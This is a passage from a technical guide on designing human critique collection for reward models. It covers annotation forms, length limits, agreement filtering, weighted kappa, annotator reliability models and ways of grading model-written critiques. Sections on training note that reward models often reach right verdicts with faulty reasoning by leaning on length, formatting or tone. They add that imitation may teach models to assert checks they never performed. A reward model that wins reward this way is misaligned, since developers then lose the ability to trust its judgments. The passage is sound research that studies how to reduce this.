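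The longer critiques suit a model that must criticise a single answer, and the justifications suit one that compares two. Comparing responses also shows differences that separate ratings can miss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, and three people guessing between "slightly better" and "slightly worse" would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. Some pairs had four or five annotators, and the researchers kept the three who agreed most, so chance agreement would be even more common for those pairs.

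When annotators see both responses, a mediocre answer can look good beside a poor one. Pan and colleagues made sure no annotator saw two versions of the same essay, partly to avoid this. But a project that is training a reward model to compare pairs needs the comparison most, and 50 words leaves little room for it. Such a project would probably do better to drop the separate critiques and ask for a fuller comparison.

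### What to put on the form

HelpSteer2 annotators wrote their justifications in a free text box with little guidance. Of these justifications, 97.8% mention both responses, but 7.6% never say which is better. Some only list strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others call the responses equal, an option the form didn't offer. NVIDIA left this 7.6% out of its training data.

A free text box lets annotators say anything, including things they know from outside the response, but software can check very little of what they write. The alternatives are easier to check but let annotators express less.

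| Form | What software can check | What the form can't express well |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Length and repeated wording | Nothing in principle, but someone must later separate the reasons |
| Rubric or tick boxes | Which faults the annotator ticked | Where a fault is, how serious it is, and faults not on the list |
| Copied or highlighted passage | Whether the passage is in the response | Missing content and outside knowledge |
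| List of separate reasons | How many reasons there are, and whether each part is filled in | How the reasons weigh against each other, unless the form asks |

Asking annotators to copy the faulty passage works well when the fault is in something the text says. McDonnell and colleagues had workers paste two or three sentences that supported their judgment. They also gave workers a fixed phrase to type when the text contained nothing suitable, and workers used it about 10% of the time. A critique form needs a similar option for when the fault is something missing from the text.

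*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) gives annotators a good instruction for highlighting, which is to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the label they chose. The same test separates core reasons from nitpicks. If an annotator would still prefer response A after someone corrected a typo in response B, the typo is a nitpick.

HelpSteer3 combined free text with tick boxes for faults such as incorrect information, missing key information, repetition and contradiction. The tick boxes remind annotators what to look for, but ticking "contains incorrect information" doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The guidelines also banned lists in the written critiques. The critiques read smoothly as a result, but GPT-5 later had to decide which remarks counted as reasons. Annotators who enter each reason in its own box make that decision themselves.

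Separate boxes don't guarantee good reasons, as Luther and colleagues found with design critiques, so each box probably needs an example beside it.

The choice of example also matters, because annotators are likely to imitate it. One sample justification in the HelpSteer2 guidelines rates the first of two short answers about renewable energy higher for its additional information about the transition to renewables, without specifying that information. Another, about photosynthesis, bases the preference on an answer's style, formatting and additional facts. Both would be weak reasons for a reward model to learn.

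### How much to write

A minimum length is meant to prevent one-line critiques, but it can encourage padding. HelpSteer3 required critiques of 50 to 250 words. Its critiques of responses average 438 characters, or roughly 75 words, and those in the Multilingual part average a little under 60 words. Many annotators evidently stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Some may have had nothing more to say, and others may have added a last sentence only to reach 50 words.

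A maximum length also affects what critiques cover. HelpSteer2 had no limit on justifications, which averaged 483 characters. HelpSteer3 had a limit of 50 words, and the average fell to 215 characters. Wang and colleagues searched both sets for words linked to particular qualities. The share of justifications with a word about correctness fell from 67.7% to 49.4%, and the share with one about length or detail fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. The prompts differed, but the researchers attribute the drop to the limit. The drop is acceptable if annotators kept their main reason and cut the rest, but a word search can't show whether they did.

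When McDonnell and colleagues gave workers no guidance on length, the workers pasted excerpts too short to explain their judgments. The team settled on excerpts of two or three sentences, because a second worker checking a long excerpt might as well read the whole page. For critiques, a project could ask for one to three reasons and set no minimum number of words. An annotator who finds no fault should be able to say so and name what they checked.

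### Verdict before or after the critique

An annotator who picks a winner first may then look for reasons to support the choice. HelpSteer3's guidelines list the ratings and the preference before the two written explanations, and each explanation must open with the verdict. The justification, for example, starts with "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2" or a variant. This format makes the text easy for software to process, but it also means the annotator settles on a verdict before writing down any reason.

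HelpSteer2 annotators could put the verdict anywhere in their justifications, and 57.6% put it only in the first sentence, compared with 7.3% only in the last. Their sample justifications also began with the verdict. NVIDIA separated the verdict sentence from the explanation so that a model could learn to write either one first. But moving the sentence doesn't change the order in which the annotator thought, so it doesn't correct a reason that the annotator invented to fit the verdict.

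None of these papers directly compares asking for reasons before the judgment with asking for them after. Asking for reasons first seems safer, since it takes no extra work and gives annotators a chance to notice that their reasons contradict the judgment they were about to make.

Annotators also need to be allowed to say that they see no difference. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* notes that projects often give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. Its own annotators chose their labels, and could mark a sentence's tone as "neutral" so that nobody had to give evidence for a feeling they didn't see. NVIDIA instead made annotators choose, so that they would commit to a preference and look for small differences. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, an annotator who sees a tie should slightly prefer the shorter response. The honest justification is then "it is shorter",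 which doesn't describe quality, and the 10-word minimum encourages annotators to write something more impressive.

### Which tools to allow

NVIDIA encouraged HelpSteer3 annotators to check facts with a search engine, using free public pages. Encouragement alone isn't enough, since Hosking and colleagues also told their workers to check facts online, and the workers still missed errors. Requiring a source for every factual reason would push annotators harder to check, and would let a reviewer verify the reason in seconds. NVIDIA's guidelines forbid links in critiques, which makes sense for text that a model will imitate, but the form could have a separate box for sources, and the project could remove them before training.

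The guidelines also forbid annotators to copy anything written by AI, partly because the project is paying for human critiques and partly because the terms of use of some commercial models restrict what a developer may do with their output. Even an annotator who only asks a chatbot for advice may adopt its opinion. *Arguments that Alter Minds* reports that reasons written by language models sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is.

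Researchers who ban annotators from using language models need to define what counts as use. Search engines now often put a model-written summary above the results, and an annotator may not think of reading it as using a chatbot.

### Code and other languages

Wang and colleagues added instructions for two parts of HelpSteer3. Code annotators had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Multilingual annotators had to penalise a response in the wrong language, and the size of the penalty depended on how much the mistake affected the user. If the prompt is in Chinese, an answer in English loses two points because the user can probably read English, while an answer in Japanese loses four.

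The extra instructions appear to have changed what annotators wrote. Words about length or detail occur in 38.0% of the Code justifications and 31.3% of the General ones, and the researchers think the instruction about comments is the likely cause. A reward model trained on these critiques may therefore give weight to comments partly because NVIDIA told annotators to. This is fine if users want comments, but each instruction in the guidelines also helps determine what the model will reward.

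All critiques are in English, including those of answers in other languages, so researchers only have to check one language and the critic model only has to write in one. But an annotator fluent in Korean must explain in English why a Korean phrase sounds unnatural, which may be one reason the multilingual critiques are so short.

### Does asking for reasons improve the labels?

Papers on reward models sometimes claim that annotators judge more carefully when they have to explain themselves. The best evidence comes from an experiment that McDonnell and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers judged 700 web pages in two versions of the task, one asking only for a judgment and the other also asking for an excerpt copied from the page. Five workers judged each page in each version. The researchers compared the answers with official judgments from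 TREC, a programme for evaluating search engines.

| | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they computed these figures, so the gain came entirely from asking for them. Asking also added little time. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without it, though those who gave excerpts took longer to reach that speed. The excerpts also made checking easier. A second worker who saw the first one's judgment and excerpt could confirm or change the judgment, and these pairs reached 85%, about the same as five workers who gave no reasons.

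Some of the gain may come from self-selection. People choose their tasks on Mechanical Turk, and those who wanted to click through quickly may have avoided the version that required copying. Self-selection would still help a project that recruits on an open marketplace, but not one whose vendor assigns the work.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reviews tests that asked workers for free-text reasons and reports mixed results. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answers and then reconsider them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same budget on more labels raised it further. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking for justifications alone didn't make image labels more accurate. When Alonso (2009) required written feedback, many workers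 submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out.

Workers must find the evidence to paste an excerpt, but they can write "this page is relevant to the topic" without looking. This may explain the difference in results, and it is another reason to ask annotators to copy the passage that shows a fault.

None of these experiments used preference labels for chatbot answers. HelpSteer2's annotators all had to justify their preferences, but their agreement before filtering was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It is plausible that giving reasons improves preference labels, but these studies don't establish it. A project can test this by randomly assigning some pairs to annotators who give only a label and others to annotators who also give reasons, then comparing both sets of labels with an expert's. For a fair comparison, the project should spend the money it saves by not collecting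 reasons from the first group on more labels.

### Signs that critiques are going wrong

Workers sometimes keep reusing a sentence once it has been accepted. CoS-E is a dataset of crowdsourced reasons for answers to common-sense questions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that 119 of the 1,221 reasons in its development set are the sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which seemed valid in only one of those cases. A search for repeated text would have found it in minutes. In data like HelpSteer3, the search should skip the required opening sentence, which would otherwise make every critique look copied.

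Poor reasons can also affect the model trained on them. *REV* (2022) found that a model trained on CoS-E wrote reasons that supported the answer but added little information, and the researchers suspect the training data was the cause. They asked human judges whether a reason justifies the answer and whether it does more than repeat the answer. Those two questions would also work as a quick check before accepting a critique.

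Invented reasons are much harder to spot, because they can be true of the response. When a language model sorted HelpSteer2's justifications by topic, only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, although earlier studies had found that such qualities influence people's judgments. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But tone may have influenced annotators, who then wrote about accuracy because they knew the guidelines ranked it higher.

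Text pasted from a chatbot is hard to recognise by style alone, so how it was entered is better evidence. NVIDIA's writing rules for HelpSteer3 make style even harder to judge by, because they require complete sentences, correct spelling, no first person and a fixed opening, which make careful human critiques look rather like a chatbot's. Both vendors took measures against the use of language models, but the paper doesn't describe them or report how often annotators broke the rule. A project should ask its vendor for that figure and how it was measured.

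| Problem | Signs | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | The same sentence under unrelated prompts | Require a copied passage from each response |
| Praise without comparison | The critique would still make sense if the other response were different | Ask whether the other response has the same strength or fault |
| Reasons invented to fit the verdict | The reason applies equally to both responses, or the copied passage doesn't show it | Ask for reasons first, and allow "no real difference" |
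| Padding | Many critiques just over the minimum, with restated prompts or the same point twice | Count reasons instead of words |
| Text from a chatbot | Long passages pasted at once, too little time to have read the responses, near-identical critiques from different people | Log pastes and timing, and ask the annotator to explain the critique in a short call |

None of these signs is proof. An annotator might draft in a word processor and paste the result, and two careful people may describe an obvious fault in nearly the same words. Using the signs to decide whose work to read is fairer than rejecting anyone automatically.

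### An instruction for one item

The HelpSteer2 guidelines contain a useful test case in which a user asks for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 lists photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and planting forests, marked D to G.

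An instruction in the style of HelpSteer3 might be:

> Choose the better response and explain your choice in 10 to 50 words. Begin with "Response 1 is better than Response 2" or the reverse. Avoid vague statements.

An annotator could reply:

> Response 1 is better than Response 2. It follows the instructions more closely and is accurate, clear and relevant, while Response 2 contains some mistakes.

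The verdict is right, and the critique has the requested length and opening. But the explanation could apply to thousands of other pairs, and the annotator could have written it after glancing at the capital letters. The instruction to "avoid vague statements" didn't help, because people who write vaguely rarely think they are being vague. NVIDIA's sample justification for this pair is better because it mentions the capital letters, but it refers only to "incorrect facts about respiration" without saying what they are.

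An improved instruction would ask for the evidence directly:

> Read the request and both responses. Use a search engine to check any fact you aren't sure of, and paste the page's address into the source box. Do not use a chatbot or the AI summary above the search results. Give one to three reasons why one response is better. For each reason, copy the words that show it, or write "missing" and name what is missing. Then say in one sentence what is right or wrong, and whether the other response has the same strength or fault. Choose the better response, or "no real difference". Mark the reason that decided your choice. If you would have chosen the same response without it, mark a different one. There is no minimum length. Here is an example of a reason: "'England won the Euro 2024.' Spain won, and the user asked for the winner. The other response names Spain."

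With this instruction, an annotator who knows no biology has a good chance of finding the worst fault in Response 2. Its item on respiration says the process consumes oxygen, and the next sentence recommends more respiration as a way to release oxygen. Anyone looking for a passage to copy can see the contradiction and explain it without looking anything up.

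## How to filter and combine several critiques of one response

Two careful annotators could critique the oxygen example differently, one writing about the capital letters and the other about respiration. Many projects collect several critiques of each response, so they need rules for which ones to keep and how to merge them. Most of the recent experiments use one of two sets of rules, which treat disagreement in opposite ways. NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3 favours annotators who agree, while the clean-up in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* keeps reasons that only one person gave.

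### Keeping the three closest ratings

The filter in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) began with three annotators rating a response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The team kept the three ratings closest together, and dropped the item if even those differed by more than 2.

HelpSteer3 used the same rule with three to five annotators per item. It applied the rule to critiques, based on how helpful each annotator had rated the response, and to preference labels, which run from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) with no 0. It also removed any item if even one annotator chose "neither response is valid".

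Wang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2-Preference in which four annotators chose −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points, so the item is removed. If a fifth annotator had chosen 2, the closest three would have been 2, 2 and 3. The item would have stayed in the dataset with a clear preference for response 2 and no record of the two annotators who disagreed.

The rule never drops an item with five preference labels, because at least three of the five people must favour the same response, and their labels are at most 2 points apart. It also never drops an item with five helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, because either the lowest three or the highest three must lie within 2 points of each other. Asking more people therefore makes it easier to find three who agree, whether or not they are right.

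The filter uses only the ratings, so it keeps or drops each critique along with its author's rating, regardless of its reasons. The three critiques it keeps can give quite different reasons. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people who rate a response similarly may notice different things to improve.

### Splitting critiques and merging the reasons

Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, start from the critiques that this filter left. Their instructions to GPT-5 amount to five steps:

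1. Split the annotators' comments into separate reasons.
2. Keep only reasons that point to a specific problem, adding detail from the responses where a comment is vague.
3. Remove general remarks that can't be made specific.
4. Merge duplicates, keeping the more specific version.
5. Ignore statements that conflict with one another, and record why.

The researchers then kept only the items with three to seven reasons.

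None of these steps requires two people to give the same reason. In one example, a user asked which season of the television series *Continuum* showed people's minds being wiped for not paying taxes. One annotator objected that response 1 included irrelevant information and that response 2 invented part of the plot. Another found no source for response 2's claim about debt collection, and a third found response 2 confusing. The final list has four reasons, each from one person. In the example about Margaret Thatcher and hypnosis, two annotators gave the same reason in only one of three cases. If the researchers had kept only reasons that a majority gave, one of the seven reasons in these two lists would have remained.

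The conflict rule can discard useful critiques. If one annotator writes that a function works and another that it fails on an empty file, GPT-5 is instructed to ignore both statements, although the second may be the most useful reason in the set. In the Thatcher example, one comment praised response 1 for naming the right person, Geoffrey Howe, and another complained that it hadn't pointed out the user's mistake over the name, but neither is on the final list. A project would do better to send conflicting statements to a person.

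The minimum of three reasons also has a drawback. It removes the very short lists that careless critics write, but also those that good critics write when an item has one decisive fault. For example, when one response names the wrong winner of Euro 2024, a good critic may need only one reason.

Merging can also go too far and combine separate errors. For their creative-writing set, the same researchers had Gemini 3 Flash combine the comments. In the example about the Oz laser system, it put response B's wrong journal and two other errors into one entry. A reward model that finds only the wrong journal will then match just part of that entry, even though it has fully identified one of the three errors.

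Some evidence supports training on critiques from more than one person. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then a verdict. It scored 86.1% with one justification per pair and 88.1% with up to three on RewardBench, an older test of whether reward models pick the better response. Most of the gain came from pairs of chat responses that were hard to tell apart, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.2%. The model trained on up to three justifications also had nearly four times as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

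### Weighted kappa

NVIDIA reports how well its annotators agreed as a weighted Cohen's kappa. The version it uses compares the squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same item with the squared difference expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same item) / (average squared difference when ratings are paired at random).

Kappa is 1 if annotators always give the same rating, and 0 if their ratings of the same item are no closer than ratings of unrelated items. Disagreements are weighted by the square of the difference between ratings, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. NVIDIA chose a measure for pairs of annotators because HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and the same people seldom rated the same items.

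The figures for HelpSteer3's preference labels are high in every part:

| Part | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of the combined preference |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| STEM | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.70 |

Wang and colleagues computed these figures after removing the outlying labels and the items with large disagreements, and that step alone can produce high agreement. The figures therefore don't show that General annotators, who needed no credentials, judged as well as the specialists. If five people chose their preferences at random, their kappa would be 0. As shown above, the filter would drop none of their items, and the three closest labels would have a kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, depending on whether the gap between −1 and 1 counts as one step or two.

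In NVIDIA's earlier datasets, annotators agreed more than chance would predict even before filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 before filtering, 0.843 after it, and 0.878 once the team had also removed pairs whose average preference rounded to 0. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. The rise to 0.706 came partly from clearer guidelines, but the team also kept only the three closest ratings for each response and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, excluding about half of the annotations.

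If General annotators had disagreed more than specialists at first, the filter would have hidden much of the difference. The share of labels and items removed from each part would be more informative than the final kappa, and a project should ask its vendor for that share and the kappa calculated before filtering.

The comparison is also flawed because the parts contain different prompts and the figures measure agreement on how strong a preference is, not on the reasons for it.

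Even the lower kappa for Multilingual doesn't mean that its annotators agreed less. They gave milder verdicts, so ratings paired at random were closer together, and the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more. A rough calculation from the table's two columns gives an average squared difference between annotators' ratings of 0.8 to 0.9 in all four parts.

Filtering by agreement may still improve a reward model, but the evidence is indirect. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on several datasets. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 66.1% with the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and 73.9% with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they didn't filter workers by agreement and banned only a few who did very poor work. The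 datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

### When one annotator is right

Suppose a response has a subtle fault, such as the flaw in the "/safedir" code, and each of five annotators has a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one notices it 83% of the time. At least three notice it only 16% of the time. If those who notice call the response slightly helpful (1) and the others call it perfectly helpful (4), the filter works like this:

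| Annotators who notice the fault | Chance | Critiques that the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Three that miss the fault |
| One or two | 67% | Three that miss the fault |
| Three or more | 16% | Three that report it |

When an annotator notices the fault, the filter discards their critique four times out of five, leaving three annotators who all rate the response as perfect. The discarded critiques mainly concern serious faults, because an annotator who mentions a minor one will probably give a rating close to everyone else's, and the filter will keep their critique.

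HelpSteer2's extra annotators don't solve this. If one of the first three people reports the fault, their ratings are 3 points apart, so two more people rate the response. The complaint then becomes the majority view only if both of them also notice the fault, which happens 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues defend the filter in *HelpSteer3* by reporting that outliers "tend to be mistaken". Their example is almost the same as the one above, with one annotator calling a response slightly helpful and four calling it perfectly helpful. They base the claim on reading some of the early feedback and give no counts. They also write that large disagreements usually mean that someone overlooked or misunderstood something important, but the majority could as easily have made that mistake.

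Even if outlier critiques are usually wrong, filtering them out can discard most of the real faults. Suppose 10% of responses have a subtle fault, and each annotator wrongly reports one in 5% of the rest. When exactly one of five annotators complains, the complaint is right only 16% of the time. If half of the responses have such a fault, it is right 64% of the time. Whether to trust an outlier therefore depends on how common faults are and how often annotators invent them. A project can estimate both from a sample that an expert has checked.

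A second check of lone complaints avoids having to choose between the two rules. Another person sees the response and the complaint, along with the passage it refers to, and decides whether the complaint is true. This is usually easier than finding the fault, as OpenAI's contractors showed when they removed many of CriticGPT's false claims. Suppose the checker confirms 90% of true complaints and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. With the rates above, and assuming that annotators who invent a fault in a response all invent the same one, the three rules compare as follows:

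| Rule | Real faults that survive | Sound responses left with a false complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every complaint | 83% | 23% |
| Keep complaints from at least three people | 16% | 0.1% |
| Also check complaints from one or two people | 77% | 5% |

If 10% of responses are faulty, about 27% of all responses need a check. The checker must know the subject if the complaint depends on outside knowledge, but anyone can check a complaint that quotes a contradiction in the response. A confident but false complaint might persuade the checker, so the project should include some complaints known to be false and measure how many the checker accepts. When a complaint is confirmed, the project should also correct the rating or preference label and remove critiques that called the response perfect.

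### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A project that knows which annotators are careful can give their complaints more weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate this without knowing the right answers. Their method gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they miss a fault that exists and how often they report one that doesn't. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, it then alternates between two calculations:

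1. Given the current error rates, calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
2. Given those probabilities, recalculate each annotator's error rates and how common each label is.

The first round can start from the majority vote, and the calculation stops when the numbers settle. For one item, the probability of a true label k is proportional to

(how common k is) × P(annotator 1's label if k is true) × P(annotator 2's label if k is true) × …

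The example of the subtle fault shows what this adds to a vote. An average annotator notices 30% of faults and reports one in 5% of sound responses. A careful one notices 60% and reports only 1%. If 10% of responses have a fault and the other annotators report nothing, the formula gives:

| Who reports the fault | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| One average annotator of five | 16% |
| One careful annotator of five | 66% |
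| Two average annotators of five | 62% |
| Three average annotators of five | 93% |

A majority vote would reject the complaint in the first three rows. The formula gives little weight to an annotator not mentioning a fault, because average annotators miss most faults.

In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) with three, five or seven annotators per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The gap widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed more than they invented, as non-experts seem to do. A simpler method that gave each annotator a single weight based on agreement with the consensus hardly beat majority vote. Its median weight was the same for expert and mediocre annotators, which suggests that agreement with others is a poor measure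 of an annotator's skill.

The method makes three assumptions that may hold for simulated annotators but not for real ones. It assumes that each item has one true label, which is doubtful for preferences about tone or style. It assumes that an annotator has the same error rates on every item, although expertise varies with the subject. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) includes this condition in its version of the formula.

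The most worrying assumption for critiques is that annotators make errors independently. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed factual errors more often when the response sounded confident. If four annotators believe the same confident falsehood and an expert doesn't, the method may rate the expert as unreliable. The GitHub study reduced this risk by starting its estimates from 400 human labels that it treated as correct. A critique project could start from items that an expert has adjudicated.

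The method also needs enough judgments from each annotator. HelpSteer3's preference data has roughly 20 to 30 judgments per annotator, assuming each item had three to five. A full table of error rates for six preference options has 30 unknowns per annotator, so the estimates would be very noisy. Using only two labels, such as "fault" and "no fault", reduces this to two unknowns.

Later methods change some of these assumptions. GLAD accounts for the difficulty of each item and gives the probability of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. With α at 2, an easy item (β = 1) gives 88% and a hard one (β = 0.1) gives 55%. This treats a hard item as one where people guess, but 70% of annotators give the same wrong answer on a subtle fault, which is worse than guessing. MACE, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response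 Models* (2026) describes it, assumes that annotators either give the true label or produce noise, so it is useful for finding people who click at random but less useful for finding those who are careful and uninformed.

### Reliability in recent reward learning

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate reliability while training the reward model. They add a trust value α to the Bradley–Terry formula for each annotator:

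P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 points higher than B, an annotator with a trust value of α = 1 should prefer A 88% of the time, and one with α = 0 should prefer it half the time. An annotator with α = −1 should prefer A only 12% of the time, so the model learns from that person's labels by reversing them. Training adjusts the trust values and the scores together.

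Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one doesn't need several people to judge the same item. The model estimates each person's reliability by comparing their labels with the scores it has learned from everyone. It would therefore suit a project with thousands of annotators who seldom overlap. It does need most annotators to be reliable, because reversing every score and every reliability value at once fits the data equally well. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method learned scores in the right direction about 99% of the time. Its other tests used simulated control tasks, such as robot movements, so they don't show how well it works for chatbot responses.

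A single trust value per person is also too crude for a pool with mixed expertise. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work by Czempin and colleagues that lets an annotator's expertise vary with the context. They also describe methods for language models. RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability and whether each label is correct, RGPO gives more weight to judgments on which reliable annotators agree, and RAPL weights individual judgments when training a reward model.

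*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* uses only preference labels, and it describes the other methods as using judgments too, without mentioning written critiques. Its review covers preference-based learning, so a method for critiques may exist elsewhere. These methods would still help a little with labels that come with critiques, since a project could give more weight to critiques by trusted annotators. But an annotator with a high trust value can give a false reason for a correct verdict.

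A project could also apply Dawid and Skene's method to the reasons themselves. After splitting and merging the critiques, it would list every fault reported in a response and record which annotators mentioned it. The method would treat each fault as a yes-or-no item and estimate whether it is real. Annotators may distort the result by leaving out faults because they ran out of space or thought them minor, so the form should ask for all the faults they noticed. Faults that nobody reported also never enter the list, which makes annotators look more observant than they are. If five people each notice 30% of subtle faults, each will seem to notice 36% of those on the list. Planted errors correct for this, because the project knows about them even when every annotator misses them.

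## How to train a reward model on critiques

Outcome reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful judgment. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the share of correct verdicts that came with a faulty critique ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for RM-R1, a reward model trained on outcome reward. On 500 mathematics problems, they almost never found a right answer with invalid reasoning.

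Guessing alone could produce rates like these. Suppose a model judges 59% of pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right on about 79% of pairs, compared with 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, and 26% of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Real models probably rely on length, formatting and tone, which agree with annotators somewhat more often than chance, and outcome reward strengthens those habits whenever they lead to the right verdict.

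The rates depend on the reference critiques. *R-Align* used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the human reviews of each HelpSteer3 pair into one reference and to judge models' critiques against it. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 12%, less than half the figure above. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 6%, perhaps partly because it wrote the references. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a rate of 46%, so the problem is serious for models of the size that most projects train.

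A reward model can read critiques as extra input, learn to write similar ones, or have its own critiques graded against them. Most recent experiments use grading.

### Reading critiques as input

A scalar reward model normally computes a score from a prompt and a response. Developers can also include a critique in the input. Given the critique "the second step divides by zero", the model doesn't have to find the error and only has to recognise that it is serious.

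Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues used language models to write critiques and trained reward models to take them as input (*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, 2024). In the first version of the paper, they reported that good critiques raised the reward models' benchmark scores and poor ones lowered them. A reward model that relies on a critic also inherits the critic's mistakes.

In Critic-RM, Yu, Chen and colleagues had the reward model write the critiques itself. They generated several for each response, kept those that agreed with the human preference labels, and trained the model both to write critiques and to score responses. The filter checks only whether a critique agrees with the label, so a false critique that favours the preferred response could still pass.

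Neither method uses human critiques. A project that has human critiques should be wary of giving them to the reward model directly, because the model would be trained on human text but later be given text from a critic model. The opening sentences that HelpSteer3 requires also reveal the verdict, so a reward model could learn to copy it and ignore everything else. Deleting those sentences would help, though a list of complaints would still make the verdict obvious.

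Developers can also give the reward model criteria as input, as NVIDIA did with the principles in *RLBFF*. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this suits tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries. In open conversation, the qualities that matter change with each request, so they're hard to list beforehand.

### Imitating human critiques

In imitation training, the model sees a pair of responses and learns to predict the human critique word by word. Li and colleagues tested this as a baseline in *EnGRICH* (October 2026). They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, for three passes each over about 12,000 HelpSteer3 examples with critiques. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

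| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Outcome reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |

Imitation had mixed results for both models. Qwen3-4B lost 6.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.7 on RM-Bench, but gained 4.9 on HREF, which tests agreement with human preferences about following instructions. Gemma gained 8.8 points on RewardBench 2 and lost 3.3 on LitBench, which covers creative writing. Both models did better with outcome reward, but that training used 60,000 pairs, five times as many as imitation used, so the comparison favors outcome reward.

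The loss in imitation training weights every word equally, so "Response B is" counts as much as the name of the fault. Human critiques also usually record only the result of a check. An annotator who ran the code may write "B crashes on an empty list" without describing the test, and a model trained to imitate this may learn to make such claims without working through the code. This would probably affect a small model more because it has weaker knowledge, which fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

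NVIDIA's model for HelpSteer2-Preference learned to imitate human-written justifications and did well on RewardBench, so imitation can work. Imitation is also useful preparation for other methods, including EnGRICH.

### Grading the model's own critiques

Human critiques can also be used as references for grading the critiques a reward model writes. GRPO samples several attempts at the same pair and computes each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Only differences within a group matter, so a project can teach the model to write better critiques by rewarding good critiques more than poor ones that reach the same verdict.

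Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. A language model extracts the core reasons from the human critique and from the attempt, and calculates the F1 between them, the figure that combines precision and recall. The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format;
- 0 if the verdict is wrong;
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5;
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less.

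The process weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a good critique adds.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two kinds of reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × AP.

Average precision (AP) is related to rationale consistency but also depends on the order of the model's reasons. It is calculated by going down the model's list and, at each reason that matches a human reason, taking the share of reasons matched so far. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and last match. Then AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.417. If the unmatched reason came last, AP would be (1/1 + 2/2) / 4, or 0.5. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower AP, so it doesn't discourage long lists the way F1 does.

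*R-Align* uses the strictest rule. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and a judge model finds that the critique names the decisive factors in the reference, and 0 otherwise.

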